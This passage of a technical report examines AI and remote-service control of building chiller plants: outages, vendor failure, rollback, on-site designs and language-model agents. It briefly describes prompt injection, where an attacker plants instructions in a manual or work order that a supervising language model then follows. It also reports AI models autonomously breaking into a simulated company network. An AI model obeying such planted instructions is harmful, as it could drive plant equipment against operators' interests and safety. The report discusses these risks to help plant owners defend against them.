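BCOOLER sent only commands that it predicted would respect the limits. A large measured violation therefore meant that the prediction had failed, that the plant had not responded as expected or that a sensor was wrong. In any of these cases, the next command from the same model would be based on the same mistake. Small violations were weaker evidence of such a problem. The plant had sometimes violated the limits under the old rules too, so with no tolerance the trials would have stopped constantly.

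If no candidates remain, the service could repeat its last command, which becomes less suitable with time, or drop one of the limits, which means deciding within a minute which limit matters least. The local rules avoid both problems because they always produce an output, and the operators already know how the rules behave.

The switch also had to be automatic because nobody watches a plant continuously at night. After a total loss of cooling, the example plant's water could warm by more than 4 K in the half hour a person might take to respond.

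The right threshold depends on what the plant protects. The hotel system can promote a unit from shadow mode to active control after at least five hours with a predicted violation rate below 40%, and it demotes the unit if the measured rate reaches 60%. The gap between the two numbers helps prevent constant switching. A limit as loose as 60% might be tolerable for comfort in a hotel room, but it would trigger demotion far too late for a room full of servers. The system has run only in shadow mode, so the thresholds are untested in live control.

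### Model updates and rollback

Daily retraining means about 90 releases in a three-month trial, and any of them could introduce a fault. At two o'clock each night, the hotel system trains a candidate model on recorded data and scores it on data from Sundays kept out of the training set. If a score shows that the candidate's predictions of the long-term results of the building's own actions are badly wrong, its estimates of how much better it would do no longer count. A candidate that passes replaces the current model's file in one step, and the system can go back by copying the old file into place.

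Sundays are a convenient test set for a hotel, but they would be a poor test of a model meant to run an office on a Monday morning. The next step is shadow mode, which shows what commands the new model would give under current conditions, but not their effects, because the plant never carries them out. After replaying sixty days of data, the developers of the hotel system concluded that it was fit to take control, but that only live operation could show whether it was better than the existing controller.

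A vendor that serves many plants can limit the damage from a faulty update by installing it at a few plants first. It should wait to update the rest until those plants have run under different weather and loads, because a week of mild weather won't reveal a fault that appears only on hot days.

Rollback has to restore the facility's configuration along with the model. BCOOLER kept its sensor list, settings, objective and limits in a separate configuration for each facility. If the vendor restores last month's model but leaves this month's configuration in place, the plant gets a combination that nobody has tested. Rollback also can't undo a change in the plant. If a technician recalibrated the sensors yesterday, the older model is probably worse than the current one.

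### A compromised vendor

An attacker who takes over a vendor's systems can send harmful commands under the vendor's identity. The signatures are correct, the heartbeat is regular, and the values may all be within range. The attacker could also reach every plant the vendor serves.

Most of the detection methods help little if an attacker controls the service, because they run on the vendor's computers. The attacker can ignore the service's uncertainty estimates and skip its release tests. That leaves the on-site admission checks, measured limits, local rules and interlocks, which protect the facility only if the vendor's account can't change them. If the vendor can change the site's limits remotely, perhaps for easier maintenance, one break-in could compromise both the service and the safeguards.

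Recent tests make this threat more credible. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network without human help in every run they completed. The network had strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in every attempt. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts, and its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.

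The models' cyber safeguards were switched off, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. The test also targeted a company network rather than a cooling plant, so it is more relevant to the vendor, whose network connects to the plants, than to the chillers.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) responded the same day. Its *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) argues that AI progress changes the risks for all organizations. Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the agency urged them to revisit their risk assessments. A few weeks earlier, NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) had warned of AI-powered attacks on the country's critical infrastructure within two years. A plant owner can sensibly assume that the vendor will be breached at some point, and then ask how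 much harm a valid command could do before something on site stopped it.

### Language-model agents in plant operation

The remote services described so far use numerical models. Some developers now want a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, to supervise the plant. This agent would read documents and sensor data, call software tools and perhaps issue commands.

*Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (Neubauer, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 66 peer-reviewed studies published between 2023 and March 2026. It rated none ready for industry use, three close to ready and 63 suitable only for research. A "ready" rating required sustained or repeated use in real operation, which none of the studies reported. Of the 15 studies on control, 12 used only simulation.

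The best evidence on control came from an office with 30 workers, where a language model chose setpoints using heat maps, sensor readings and occupants' comments. Over about seven and a half weeks, it cut energy use by 47.9% and improved comfort by 26.4%. These effects are large, but the test covered only one office and less than a full year of weather.

The ratings have weaknesses. One person assigned them all, and some of the reviewers had co-written one of the three studies rated close to ready. The review also left out preprints and vendors' own reports, so systems in use may be more advanced than it suggests.

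At least one later system is in use. *Deploying a Control-Logic LLM Assistant in Air-Gapped Power Plants* (Fu and Gabriel, 2026) describes an assistant that the turbine maker GE Vernova installed at two gas power plants. After an emergency shutdown, an engineer may spend hours tracing which signals could have caused it. The assistant finds those signals and explains how they connect to the shutdown. It runs on site and can't write to the controls.

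Its developers gradually reduced the language model's role. In one prototype, a model that reads images extracted the control logic from a 6,979-page printout. The results for individual pages looked plausible, but only about half of the connections it extracted were correct. In another, the language model planned its own searches. The final version uses fixed software for the searches, and the model only words the answer and interprets questions that simple rules can't. In a test with 40 questions, the change cut the amount of text the model processed by a factor of 20 and made the typical answer three times as fast.

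Other projects do let a language model act. *LLMs for Agentic Home Energy Management* (2026) evaluates one that sets schedules for household appliances directly. In *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (2026), an agent runs a machine that deposits thin coatings. Both systems are much smaller than a chiller plant, where a mistake can affect a whole building.

### Whether language models should issue commands

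Speed is not a serious objection to using language models for supervisory control. Neubauer and colleagues cite a chiller-control system that took about two seconds per decision, and a chiller plant can go minutes between decisions. Language models can also use information that BCOOLER could not. For example, before choosing the next setpoint, an agent could read in a work order that a technician had recalibrated the chillers' sensors that morning, which would explain a sudden change in the readings.

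The site can also limit an agent as it would any other service. In the coating project, the machine's control software enforces the limits and the agent's access key fixes what it may do, so nothing the agent says can override them. The developers have not tested these protections against deliberate attacks, and the protections cover the machine but don't check the quality of the coating. A chiller plant's range checks have a similar gap, since a command can be safe for every machine and still cool the building badly.

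The main argument against AI control is that it can be unreliable. Neubauer and colleagues describe a fault-diagnosis model that named almost every fault correctly but gave wrong causes, and another system whose recommendations varied from run to run. An operator who reads a convincing explanation may be less likely to question a bad command. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), a survey of such systems, warns that a wrong or manipulated output can drive equipment past its limits. It finds that guarantees are weakest where the model's output goes directly to the equipment.

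Reading documents also creates a new vulnerability, because an attacker can put instructions in a manual or work order that the model then follows. Many of the systems in the review also depend on commercial models that their providers update without notice. A cooling vendor can't stage or roll back an update that it doesn't know about, so it would need a contract that guarantees a fixed model version.

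For routine setpoints, the gains so far don't seem to justify these risks. In a simulation of a hospital's chiller plant, a language-model system saved only 1.9% more energy than an expert's policy. A language model has more to offer when the hard part is dealing with documents, fault reports and conversations with operators. If it proposes setpoints, the site should check each one and be able to run without it.

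Language models can also control equipment indirectly, by writing a conventional controller that runs it. *LLMs for Agentic Home Energy Management* describes earlier work in which language-model agents wrote and debugged such a controller. A team of agents produced a working controller in 93.3% of attempts, compared with 66.7% for a single agent. Failures matter less here than in live control, because engineers can test a finished controller and reject it before it runs the plant.

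## When the cloud provider or the vendor stops the service

A remote service can stop even when the site's own connection works and the last command was sensible. The cloud that hosts it may fail, or the vendor may go bankrupt, drop the product or be ordered to withdraw it. At first, all of these look the same at the site as a broken cable. The heartbeats stop, the watchdog timer expires and the local rules take over.

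After an outage, the local rules run the plant until the service returns, usually within a day or so, and a site with a working fallback loses only some savings. If the provider or vendor withdraws the service, those rules become the plant's permanent control.

Some outages are close to a withdrawal of service. In March 2026, drone strikes damaged several Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) reports that customers had to move their work to other Amazon data centers. A vendor that kept its models and data in only one of the damaged buildings might have had nothing left to move.

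### The AWS outage of October 2025

On October 19 and 20, 2025, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, had a failure in its Northern Virginia region that lasted about 14 and a half hours. It began with the network addresses of DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services rely on. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* gives the sequence:

1. One program checked that its list of addresses was newer than the list in use, then ran unusually slowly.
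2. A second program installed a much newer list in the meantime.
3. The first program, relying on its earlier check, overwrote the newer list with its old one.
4. The second program deleted old lists as a routine clean-up, including the one now in use. The database no longer had an address, and the automatic system couldn't repair the record.

The same mistake could happen at a chiller plant if its controller checks a command's age on arrival and then queues the command. The controller should check the age again just before the command takes effect.

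Engineers restored the addresses after about two and a half hours, but parts of the region stayed impaired for almost 12 more hours. AWS's management software has to renew a lease on each physical server every few minutes. So many leases had expired that the software couldn't renew them all before the new ones expired too. Engineers had to limit incoming work and restart parts of the system by hand.

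Virtual machines that were already running kept running, but customers had trouble starting new ones until well into the next day. A remote service that ran all the time on one machine and didn't need the database might have run with very little interruption. If a service started a new machine each night to retrain its model, the retraining could have failed hours after the database was back.

An outage of this length adds little to the electricity use of a plant that has a complete sequence of operations. If the service normally saves the example plant 20 kW, about a tenth of its electricity, running on the local rules for 14.5 hours uses an extra 290 kWh.

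### Products with and without local control

The clearest reports of temperature control failing during the AWS outage concern Eight Sleep's beds, whose temperature depends on a deep-learning model in the cloud. According to the AI Incident Database's *AWS Outage Reportedly Caused AI-Enabled Eight Sleep Smart Beds to Overheat*, users lost control of their beds, which stayed at their previous settings, and some reported overheating. 404 Media's *The AWS Outage Bricked People’s $2,700 Smartbeds* describes beds with the heat turned all the way up and others stuck in a sitting position. One owner had to unplug hers. Eight Sleep confirmed it was developing an offline mode.

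The beds held their last command, which is a common response to a lost connection. That was a poor choice here because the hold had no timeout and the person in the bed couldn't change the setting.

OPB's *Amazon cloud computing outage disrupts Snapchat, Ring and many other online services* (2025) reported that the AWS outage also affected Ring doorbell cameras and Alexa speakers. For a Google outage in August 2026, Android Central's *Google Home outage left Nest devices stuck and unresponsive* lists failed voice commands, broken automatic routines and frozen displays, but no thermostat failures. A thermostat with its own sensor, schedule and buttons can keep controlling the heating when its app stops working.

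A site can keep all its control on the premises and still depend on the cloud for its alarms. In November 2026, Microsoft's email and office services failed for more than 24 hours. Haranas reports that Microsoft traced the failure to a network capacity upgrade and a hidden software bug. The Associated Press article *Microsoft outage shows the risks of relying on a single technology provider* (2026) reports disruption to police emergency calls and courts.

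During the outage, a fault in the pool dosing equipment at a German theme park hotel injured 15 guests, four of whom went to hospital. The operator said an email warning about the fault never arrived, according to EconoTimes' *German Hotel Operator Says Chlorine Alert Failed Amid Microsoft Outage; 15 Hurt* (2026). Kölner Stadt-Anzeiger's *Warnung per Mail* (2026) also attributes the injuries to missing warnings from the chlorine equipment.

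The operator has an interest in blaming Microsoft, but the weakness is real, and a cooling plant can easily have it too. The Honeywell design described earlier notifies staff of a fallback by ticket, email or phone, and one cloud provider's failure could block the first two. A plant needs at least one alarm that doesn't pass through the office network or the cloud, such as a siren or a text message from a cellular modem. For anything that can injure people quickly, such as the dosing, an interlock is better still because it stops the process even if nobody sees the alarm.

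### A data center that hosts its own cooling service

Suppose the example plant cools a data center, and the remote service runs on servers in the same building. A pump fails and the rooms warm up. The servers slow down or switch off to prevent heat damage, so the service stops sending commands during the cooling failure. The staff can't restart the servers without cooling, and if the plant can't start without the service, they can't restart the cooling either.

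A complete sequence of operations removes this circular dependency because it can start the cooling while every server is off. To do so, it must run on its own controllers with backup power, not on a virtual machine in the rooms it cools.

Less obvious circular dependencies can remain. Operators may need the data center's servers to log in to the BMS, look up a controller's network address or open the restart instructions. Similarly, during an AWS outage, the company's engineers had to repair some of their own internal tools before they could continue the recovery, and customers couldn't open support cases for almost three hours. Akamai, a cloud company that competes with AWS, points out that customers' written procedures for switching over manually assumed access to AWS interfaces that were down.

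Such a recovery would be too slow for the example plant. AWS took 50 minutes to identify the cause of its failure. With no cooling at all, the plant's water would have warmed by about 7 K in that time.

Hosting the service in a different region removes the obvious circular dependency, but regions can share hidden dependencies. During the AWS outage, users of its Redshift database in every region could not use one login method for about an hour and a half because the software called an interface in Northern Virginia. A site can look for such dependencies by listing everything its cooling needs to start and checking where each item runs.

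Haranas's list of the year's biggest outages includes a cooling failure in AWS's US East region, so the heat in this example is plausible. Local logic removes the circular dependency, but it can still be wrong. The list also includes an October 2026 outage at one of Google's London data centers, where a cable fault cut the main power feed and services were down for about six hours. Google partly blamed a local controller whose logic didn't check both the voltage and the physical position of a breaker.

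### Vendor insolvency

BuildingIQ was an early seller of cloud software that optimized heating and cooling, including automatic control that planned ahead. Memoori's *The Rise & Fall of Energy Management Software Firm, BuildingIQ* reports that the company, founded in Sydney in 2009, had its software in 1,265 buildings at its peak in the 2018 financial year. Its investors had included Siemens and Schneider Electric. The company's losses grew. The Australian stock exchange delisted it on September 6, 2022, according to Business News' *BuildingIQ Inc*.

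BuildingIQ's peak revenue was about $5 million, or roughly $4,000 per building. That is not much to pay for software, support and specialists who watch the plant. The company's delisting is evidence that a vendor with many buildings and well-known investors can fail commercially, but not that the buildings lost control, because a delisting does not itself switch off a service.

The Irish company Climote had sold up to 100,000 devices that let people control their home heating from a phone. In October 2023 its rescue plan failed, and its lawyer told the High Court that if the company stopped trading, its servers could go down and customers would be unable to use their heating. The Irish Times' *Court appoints provisional liquidators to heating control installer* (2023) reports that the judge appointed liquidators who would keep the maintenance service running until they had sold the assets.

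The lawyer was arguing for that appointment and may have described the worst case. Still, a court's decision protected the customers, and nothing in their homes did. An investor had offered a six-figure sum for the assets, less than €10 per device. A buyer at that price has bought a customer list and some goodwill, and may not want to run the old servers for long.

Insolvency can also move faster than a customer can respond. Thinxtra ran an Australian network for monitoring facilities and utilities. Its administrators took over on a Sunday and asked potential buyers to come forward by noon on Thursday, according to Grant Thornton (2025). RenewEconomy's *Australian champion of two-way smart grid technology* describes a company that went into court-ordered liquidation despite its public funding and international awards. Its technology underpinned Australia's largest commercial solar and battery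 microgrid.

### End of support

A financially healthy vendor may also stop supporting a product. In April 2025, Google gave six months' notice that it would end support for the first two generations of its Nest Learning Thermostat on October 25 (Android Central, *Google is dropping support for the first two generations of Nest*, 2025). Google said the early hardware had become increasingly hard to update.

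First- and second-generation Nest thermostats still control the heating from the wall after Google ended support for them. Google told owners in an email, which one of them posted under the title *Google Ending support for Gen 1&2 Nest Thermostats*, that existing schedules should continue uninterrupted. Owners lost the app, remote control, notifications and security updates.

They also lost a safety function. Nest's smoke alarms could previously trigger an emergency shut-off through the thermostat, but this no longer works, according to Google's *End of support for Nest Learning Thermostats (1st & 2nd gen)*. A plant owner should check whether a remote service has gradually taken on similar jobs, such as warning staff about a failing pump, because the local rules won't replace a function the owner has forgotten about.

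The old thermostats also continue to send diagnostic logs to Google. When a vendor stops updating a plant's gateway, the site should probably disconnect it, because an unpatched device that can reach the chillers is a risk and no longer provides any benefit.

A microgrid at Bucknell University in Pennsylvania lost much of its function even though its main controller was on site. The microgrid was built in 2015 for teaching and research, and a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, manages its solar panels, household loads and thermostats. Nyoyoko and Jansson (2026), in *Work-in-Progress*, explain that the computer depended on two cloud services. The weather data provider retired its service. The thermostat maker, Ecobee, kept its interface but stopped registering new developers for security reasons, so the university couldn't connect newer thermostats.

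Students and researchers rebuilt both parts. An on-site weather station now sends readings to the computer every 15 minutes. The thermostats communicate with the computer over the local network, through software that links them to Apple's HomeKit, and receive new setpoints every hour. The team first ran the revised program in simulation, then switched to live control once the data and timing looked right.

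A house-sized system is far simpler than a chiller plant, yet the first repairs still took a summer of graduate research. A review of a plant's fallback could also easily miss the fault. For example, the rules in the sequence of operations may be local but rely on an online weather forecast to adjust a water temperature.

### Remote disabling and license checks

In November 2024, some solar inverters in the United States stopped working and displayed an error message. Inverters convert the direct current from solar panels into the alternating current that buildings use. Reports at the time often said the Chinese manufacturer, Deye, had switched them off remotely, but the companies dispute what happened.

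heise online's *Photovoltaics* gives both sides. Deye says that its contracts forbid distributors to sell models without US safety certification there. Its inverters regularly check their own authorization, and a failed check triggers the message automatically. Deye denies having controlled or affected any inverter remotely. Sol-Ark, a US brand whose inverters contain Deye hardware and software, says that other sellers had sold Deye-branded inverters without authorization and that it has no control over Deye's actions. BornCity's *Deye deactivates solar inverters in USA, UK and Pakistan*, a blog post, says that only Deye inverters without an internet connection would keep working. If that is right, the check wasn't purely internal.

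It makes little difference to the owner whether an employee or a timer stopped the machine. Either way, a dispute over who may sell a product disabled equipment that the owner had already bought and installed. A plant owner can ask whether anything on site checks a license, and what happens if the check fails. If it does fail, a cooling plant should return to its local rules and never shut down.

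An update can have the same effect without any dispute. heise online's *Balcony power plants* describes an automatic Deye update after which some small inverters stopped feeding in electricity. Most of them apparently lacked a required external relay. The update installed even where owners had blocked a particular address in their firewalls. TechCentral reports that utilities typically use firewalls to prevent inverters from communicating directly with China. A firewall that permits only the connections a site needs is safer than one that blocks only specific addresses.

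### Government orders

A government can force a vendor to withdraw a service that both the vendor and its customers want to continue. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced AI models. The models became available again 19 days later, on July 1. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) discusses the case, which concerned access to AI models, not control of buildings.

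A controller like BCOOLER uses its own small neural networks, so an order of this kind wouldn't stop it. A language-model agent that depended on one of the withdrawn models would have stopped, unless its vendor switched it to another model. The substitute might choose different setpoints even with the same instructions, so the site should treat the switch as a new release and run the substitute in shadow mode first. Nineteen days is too short a time to replace a vendor, so a site needs a plan for the wait.

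### What the site keeps

When the service stops, the plant still has its machines, interlocks, local controllers and sequence of operations, but most of what made the remote service better than the old rules may be on the vendor's computers. The table assumes a service like BCOOLER and a contract that has no terms for the end of the service.

| Item | Where it usually is | After a withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
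| Sequence of operations | On site | The site keeps it, but it may be out of date |
| Sensor records | On site and with the vendor | The site keeps what it stored itself |
| Past commands and predictions | Mostly with the vendor | Lost without an export |
| Limits and sensor list | With the vendor | The site has to rebuild them |
| Model weights | With the vendor | Usually lost |
| Tuning knowledge | With staff on both sides | Partly lost |

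A saved copy of a neural network's weights, the numbers it learns in training, would be of limited use. BCOOLER's developers retrained its networks daily, so the copy would slowly stop matching the plant. It would also be useless without the software that generates and checks candidate actions.

The records of past commands are probably worth more. A plant's history under its old rules is of little use for training, but a new vendor could learn much more from a period when another service had been varying the settings. The site could save its own copy of these records every night, since they take up little space. A year of five-minute records with all 176 of the plant's measurements and BCOOLER's 12 settings comes to about 20 million numbers, or 160 megabytes.

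The limits are also worth keeping in writing, because defining them takes a lot of work and a successor would need most of them.

A site can keep some of the savings. If the records show that in certain weather the service usually chose cooler condenser water than the old rules did, an engineer can write the cooler setting for that weather into the sequence of operations. The plant would lose the finer adjustments, but it wouldn't have to go back to its old rules.

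### Notice periods, escrow and switching rights

A notice period helps when the vendor is solvent and chooses to end the service. Google's six months' notice would be enough to install another service at many plants, though perhaps not to test it in both hot and cold weather. The BCOOLER trials took three months at each site, after the engineering work. A notice period helps little in an insolvency, because a company that can't pay its staff can't keep the service running until the period ends. A government order may give the vendor no warning to pass on.

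Code escrow is meant for insolvency. The vendor deposits its source code with an independent third party, who releases it to the customer if a named event occurs, such as bankruptcy or a failure to provide support. For a learning controller, the deposit would also need to include the current weights, the plant's limits and sensor list, the programs that clean the data, and instructions for running it all. If the controller is retrained daily, the weights in a year-old deposit will be a year out of date.

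Even a complete escrow deposit needs people who can run the service from it. Luo and colleagues had specialists from three companies, and few building owners could assemble such a team after a vendor's bankruptcy. A liquidator may also dispute the release, since the code could be the most valuable asset left to sell. To test whether an escrow agreement is worth its price, the customer can have an outside engineer build the service from the deposit and run it in shadow mode. If the engineer can't do this while the vendor is still there to answer questions, nobody is likely to manage it after the vendor is gone.

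The European Union's Data Act has given cloud customers a legal right to switch providers since September 12, 2025. A provider can require at most two months' notice. It then has 30 days to complete the switch, or up to seven months if it can justify why 30 days is technically unfeasible. Afterwards the customer has at least 30 more days to retrieve data. From January 12, 2027, providers may no longer charge for switching.

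The right covers data that the customer puts into the service or generates by using it, but excludes the provider's trade secrets and intellectual property. A plant should therefore get its readings and probably its past commands, but probably not the model weights. Some of the duties also don't apply to services that are mostly custom-built for one customer, and AI control vendors do a lot of custom work at each site. The European Commission proposed loosening the switching rules in November 2025, so buyers should check the current text.

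The Data Act helps a customer who wants to leave, but its larger limitation is that it doesn't make a vendor stay in business, and a right to retrieve data is hard to use against a company whose servers are off. Regular exports work in all of these cases because they are finished before anything goes wrong, but they preserve only the records. A site that wants the optimization to continue without the vendor would have to be able to run the model on its own premises.

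### Many plants on one service

When one service controls many plants, its failure sends them all back to local rules within minutes of each other. If 200 plants each draw 150 kW more as a result, electricity demand jumps by

$$200 \times 150\ \text{kW} = 30\ \text{MW}$$

The 150 kW is a reasonable assumption. When the example plant cooled its water from 9°C to 7°C in 20 minutes, it had to remove an extra 0.7 MW of heat. A chiller that removes five units of heat per unit of electricity would need another 140 kW to do this. Once the water is cold, the only extra demand comes from the lost savings, which total 4 MW at 20 kW per plant.

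A national grid can absorb 30 MW easily. The same 30 MW could matter more to a local network if many of the plants are data centers in one area, especially on a hot afternoon when the network is already near its limit.

Two measures would reduce the jump. If each plant takes two hours to lower its water temperature, the extra demand for cooling the water falls to about 5 MW. Each plant could instead wait a random time of up to two hours before starting its 20-minute change. About 33 of the 200 plants would then be cooling their water at a typical moment, so the extra demand would also be about 5 MW. Both measures suit only plants whose water is safely below its temperature limit, because a plant whose water is already too warm has to cool it immediately.

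Restoring the service needs the same care. A backlog overwhelmed AWS's management software after the original fault was gone. A vendor with thousands of plants could have a similar problem if every gateway reconnected at once and uploaded a day of stored readings. Random delays would help here too, and the vendor could reconnect plants in groups.

An attack can also affect many sites at once. Industrial Cyber Brief's *Week of outages, plus real attacks on refrigeration controllers* (2026), an AI-drafted news item based on a security company's blog, reports that attackers changed the settings of refrigeration controllers at about 700 French supermarkets in October 2026. The item doesn't say whether the stores shared a remote service. French blood banks were also affected and moved their blood to refrigerators with no network connection.

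## Running the model on site instead

The model can also run on a computer in the building. The plant then gets its commands without an internet connection, and the optimization can continue after the vendor is gone, at least for a while. But the model can still be wrong, and somebody has to supply, update and repair it.

In a fully on-site design, the model learns and makes decisions in the building. In a split design, the vendor trains the model elsewhere and sends a finished copy to the site, where it makes decisions.

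### A hotel controller on one gateway

*From Data to Valves* gives the most detailed recent account of an on-site design. The control software runs on each hotel's single gateway, a small industrial computer with an eight-core processor and 15 GB of memory that also runs other programs. The controller sets the positions of the chilled-water valves on the hotel's air-cooling units. A local loop in the BMS normally sets these positions, so the system operates one control layer lower than BCOOLER did.

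One program, the policy runtime, keeps the five-minute clock and is the only program that communicates with the BMS. In each cycle:

1. The runtime sends the latest readings and the weather to a forecasting program, which predicts each unit's next temperature.
2. It sends the same readings and the forecast to the controller, which calculates a valve position for each unit. So far the forecast is only for the log and doesn't affect the position.
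3. The controller's software applies fixed limits to each position and returns the result.
4. The runtime writes the position to the BMS if the unit's status is "live". In shadow mode it writes nothing.

A single connection to the BMS provides one place to block every command. The other programs have no clocks of their own, so any of them can crash and restart without sending anything to the valves.

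The main fixed limit is on how far a valve can move in one cycle:

$$\bar{a}_t = \text{clip}\big(\bar{a}_{t-1} + \text{clip}(a_t - \bar{a}_{t-1},\ -10,\ 10),\ 0,\ 100\big)$$

Here $a_t$ is the position the model outputs, $\bar{a}_t$ is the position the system would send, and "clip" limits a value to the stated range. If a valve is 30% open and the model outputs 75%, the result is 40%. The calculation starts from the last command the valve carried out, regardless of what sent it, so taking over from the BMS can't cause a large jump either.

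This limits a valve's speed but not its final position. A faulty model could still close a fully open valve in ten commands, or about 50 minutes. To guard against this, the system returns a unit to shadow mode when its measured violations become too frequent. Learning can't change any of these limits, but they run in the same software as the controller, so a faulty new version could change the limits and the controller at once. A site would be safer with a second set of limits in the BMS.

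### Learning on the device

The controller's developers trained its first generation on a remote computer with a powerful graphics processor and installed a fixed copy on the gateway. The second generation learns on the gateway, using the building's records. It runs up to 10,000 small updates each night, which take about 45 minutes. The controller and the learning program together use about 5 GB of memory at peak.

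Learning on the device can go badly wrong. When the developers replayed recorded data through the original specification for the second generation, the model's valve positions drifted 49 to 90 percentage points from those of the hotel's existing controller. The version now in use penalizes actions that are far from those of the starting model.

The developers say they gave up the first generation partly because each hotel needed its own training run on the remote computer and the fixed copy couldn't adapt afterwards. But most of the trouble came from the simulator they trained it in, which was a flawed lookup of similar moments in the building's records. BCOOLER's developers trained their networks offsite on the plant's records without such a simulator, so the hotel team's experience is weak evidence against split designs in general.

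### What the shadow trial has established

Since September 19, 2026, the first-generation controller has run in shadow mode on 104 units in one hotel. It runs on a five-minute cycle and takes 172 to 188 milliseconds to make a decision for 95 units, including the exchange of data between programs. It uses one processor core and at most 2 GB of memory. A controller like this doesn't need to be hosted in the cloud for computing power, although a search through 100,000 candidates like BCOOLER's would need more.

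The forecasting results also weaken the case for pooling data from many buildings. The forecaster started from random weights, and its average error for the large air-handling units was 2.44°C over about the first two days, 1.04°C over two weeks and 0.71°C over three and a half months. It learned fastest on the fan-coil units, the small units in individual rooms, because about 200 of them train one shared model. A plant with three chillers has far fewer similar machines to learn from.

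Nobody knows yet whether the controller saves energy or improves comfort, because both generations have run only in shadow mode. The trial can't produce an energy estimate until somebody repairs a meter. In the trial, the model's output tends to swing between extremes on the fan-coil units, a type it was not trained on. The fans were off in 23% of those units' readings but always on in the data the developers had worked from.

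The developers calculate that, once the controller is live, measuring a true saving of 10% to within half its size at 68% confidence would take about four weeks, and a saving of 5% about four months. Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025) report in *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* that during a live trial in a house, a month of learned control cut the heat pump's energy use by 20.9%, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.6% to 38.3%. The occupants complained of discomfort three times, which shadow mode could not have revealed because it doesn't execute the controller's commands.

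### Faults that the tests caught

The hotel system's developers report that their tests caught two faults before the software went into production. In one, the program calculated each reward a step too early, using readings taken before the model's action could have had an effect. The model would have slowly learned the wrong behavior while the building seemed normal.

The other was a mismatch between two parts of the software. For 78 of the 104 units, the status label was "active" although the program was still withholding every command. This was harmless because no valve would have moved, but staff who relied on the label would have thought the AI was controlling most of the hotel. With the opposite mismatch, valves would be moving while the label indicated that they weren't.

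The software also won't start if a saved model doesn't match the program that loads it. If it started with random weights instead, the controller would produce meaningless valve positions while its status page looked healthy. Not starting is safe only if the BMS takes back control of the valves, so the BMS needs a watchdog on the gateway, just as it would on a cloud service.

### Commercial products in 2026

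Several companies sell AI or automation that runs at least partly on site, but the products do different jobs. FMJ's *AI at the Edge*, written by a Schneider Electric executive, describes room controllers with built-in AI. Each one measures temperature, humidity and occupancy, predicts how the room will respond and adjusts its setpoints without an internet connection, but it doesn't coordinate a chiller plant.

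Honeywell's ComfortPoint Insights, launched in July 2026, runs on the customer's own computers and works with building management systems from any maker. Technical Review Middle East's *Honeywell unveils ComfortPoint insights for on-premise data control* describes it as an analytics and visualization platform for airports, hospitals and other customers that must keep control of their data. Buyers may want on-site hosting for that reason alone, regardless of its effect on cooling.

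Some automation that links computers to cooling equipment does not use a learned controller. NVIDIA (2026) describes Mission Control, software for running large AI computing clusters that connects to the building management system (BMS). When a sensor detects a leak in a liquid-cooled rack, the software can stop the computing work and have the BMS shut off the power and close the cooling valves. It follows policies that the data center's operator sets in advance, based on where the leak is and how many devices it affects.

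Honeywell's Forge Cognition, launched in October 2026, is closer to the systems in this report. It adds AI agents and a simulation of the building to existing controls. Climate Control News' *AI platform for facility operations* (2026) calls it "self-contained", but that doesn't establish where it runs. According to e-works' *霍尼韦尔科技携手英伟达、戴尔科技推出Forge Cognition*, which carries Honeywell's announcement, it uses Dell servers and Nvidia processors, and Honeywell is still adding support for a small Nvidia computer that could sit at a customer's site. Control Global's *Honeywell’s AI tools ease the move from automation to autonomy* describes the wider Forge system as a mix of small language models on site and larger applications in the cloud. This is a kind of split design, but some decisions may still depend on the connection to the cloud, so a buyer should ask which functions keep working without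 it.

Forge Cognition's results are still early. The announcement mentions possible energy savings of up to 10% at Nvidia's headquarters, which the companies have identified but not achieved (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Honeywell Technologies launches a 'brain behind the building' with Nvidia and Dell*).

### Comparing the three designs

The table assumes that the plant has a complete sequence of operations and that the site installs no update without testing it.

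| Failure | Remote service | Split design | Fully on-site design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost internet link | Commands stop | Decisions continue, but no new models arrive | Decisions and learning continue |
| Vendor exit | Optimization ends | The last model runs until it no longer suits the plant | Optimization continues until something needs repair |
| Bad model | Bad commands | Bad commands | Bad commands |
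| Bad update | Can take effect without the site's knowledge | The site can test it first | The site can test the vendor's updates, but the nightly ones are harder to review |
| Hardware fault | The vendor moves to another machine | The site has to replace the computer | The site has to replace the computer |

With on-site hosting, commands don't travel over the internet, but the connection between the gateway and the BMS can still fail. Mulayim and colleagues cite a comparison of advanced controllers in a commercial test building, in which failures often came from communication errors between programs rather than from the control methods. An on-site model may also depend on an online weather service, as the controller of Bucknell University's microgrid did, in which case losing the internet connection still affects its decisions.

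After a vendor exit, a split design is left with a fixed model that can't adapt to changes such as a chiller fouling. A model that learns on site could adapt, but if it keeps learning for years after its developers have gone, somebody needs to notice if it starts learning the wrong thing, and few building owners employ such a person. The software may also stop working if it has to renew a license with the vendor. The owner may also lose whatever the vendor learned from other sites. Honeywell, for example, advertises that each new connection makes Forge smarter for every customer.

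Running a bad model on site doesn't make it more accurate. Honeywell's chief technology officer, Suresh Venkatarayalu, says in *'Sometimes it's more expensive than having humans'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) that customers demand 99.9999% accuracy, while the leading AI models may be at 85%. These are round numbers from an interview and don't measure the accuracy of setpoints. Still, for a system that makes 288 decisions a day, 85% accuracy would mean about 43 wrong decisions a day, and 99.9999% would mean one every nine or ten years. In all three designs, the admission checks have to catch the extra errors.

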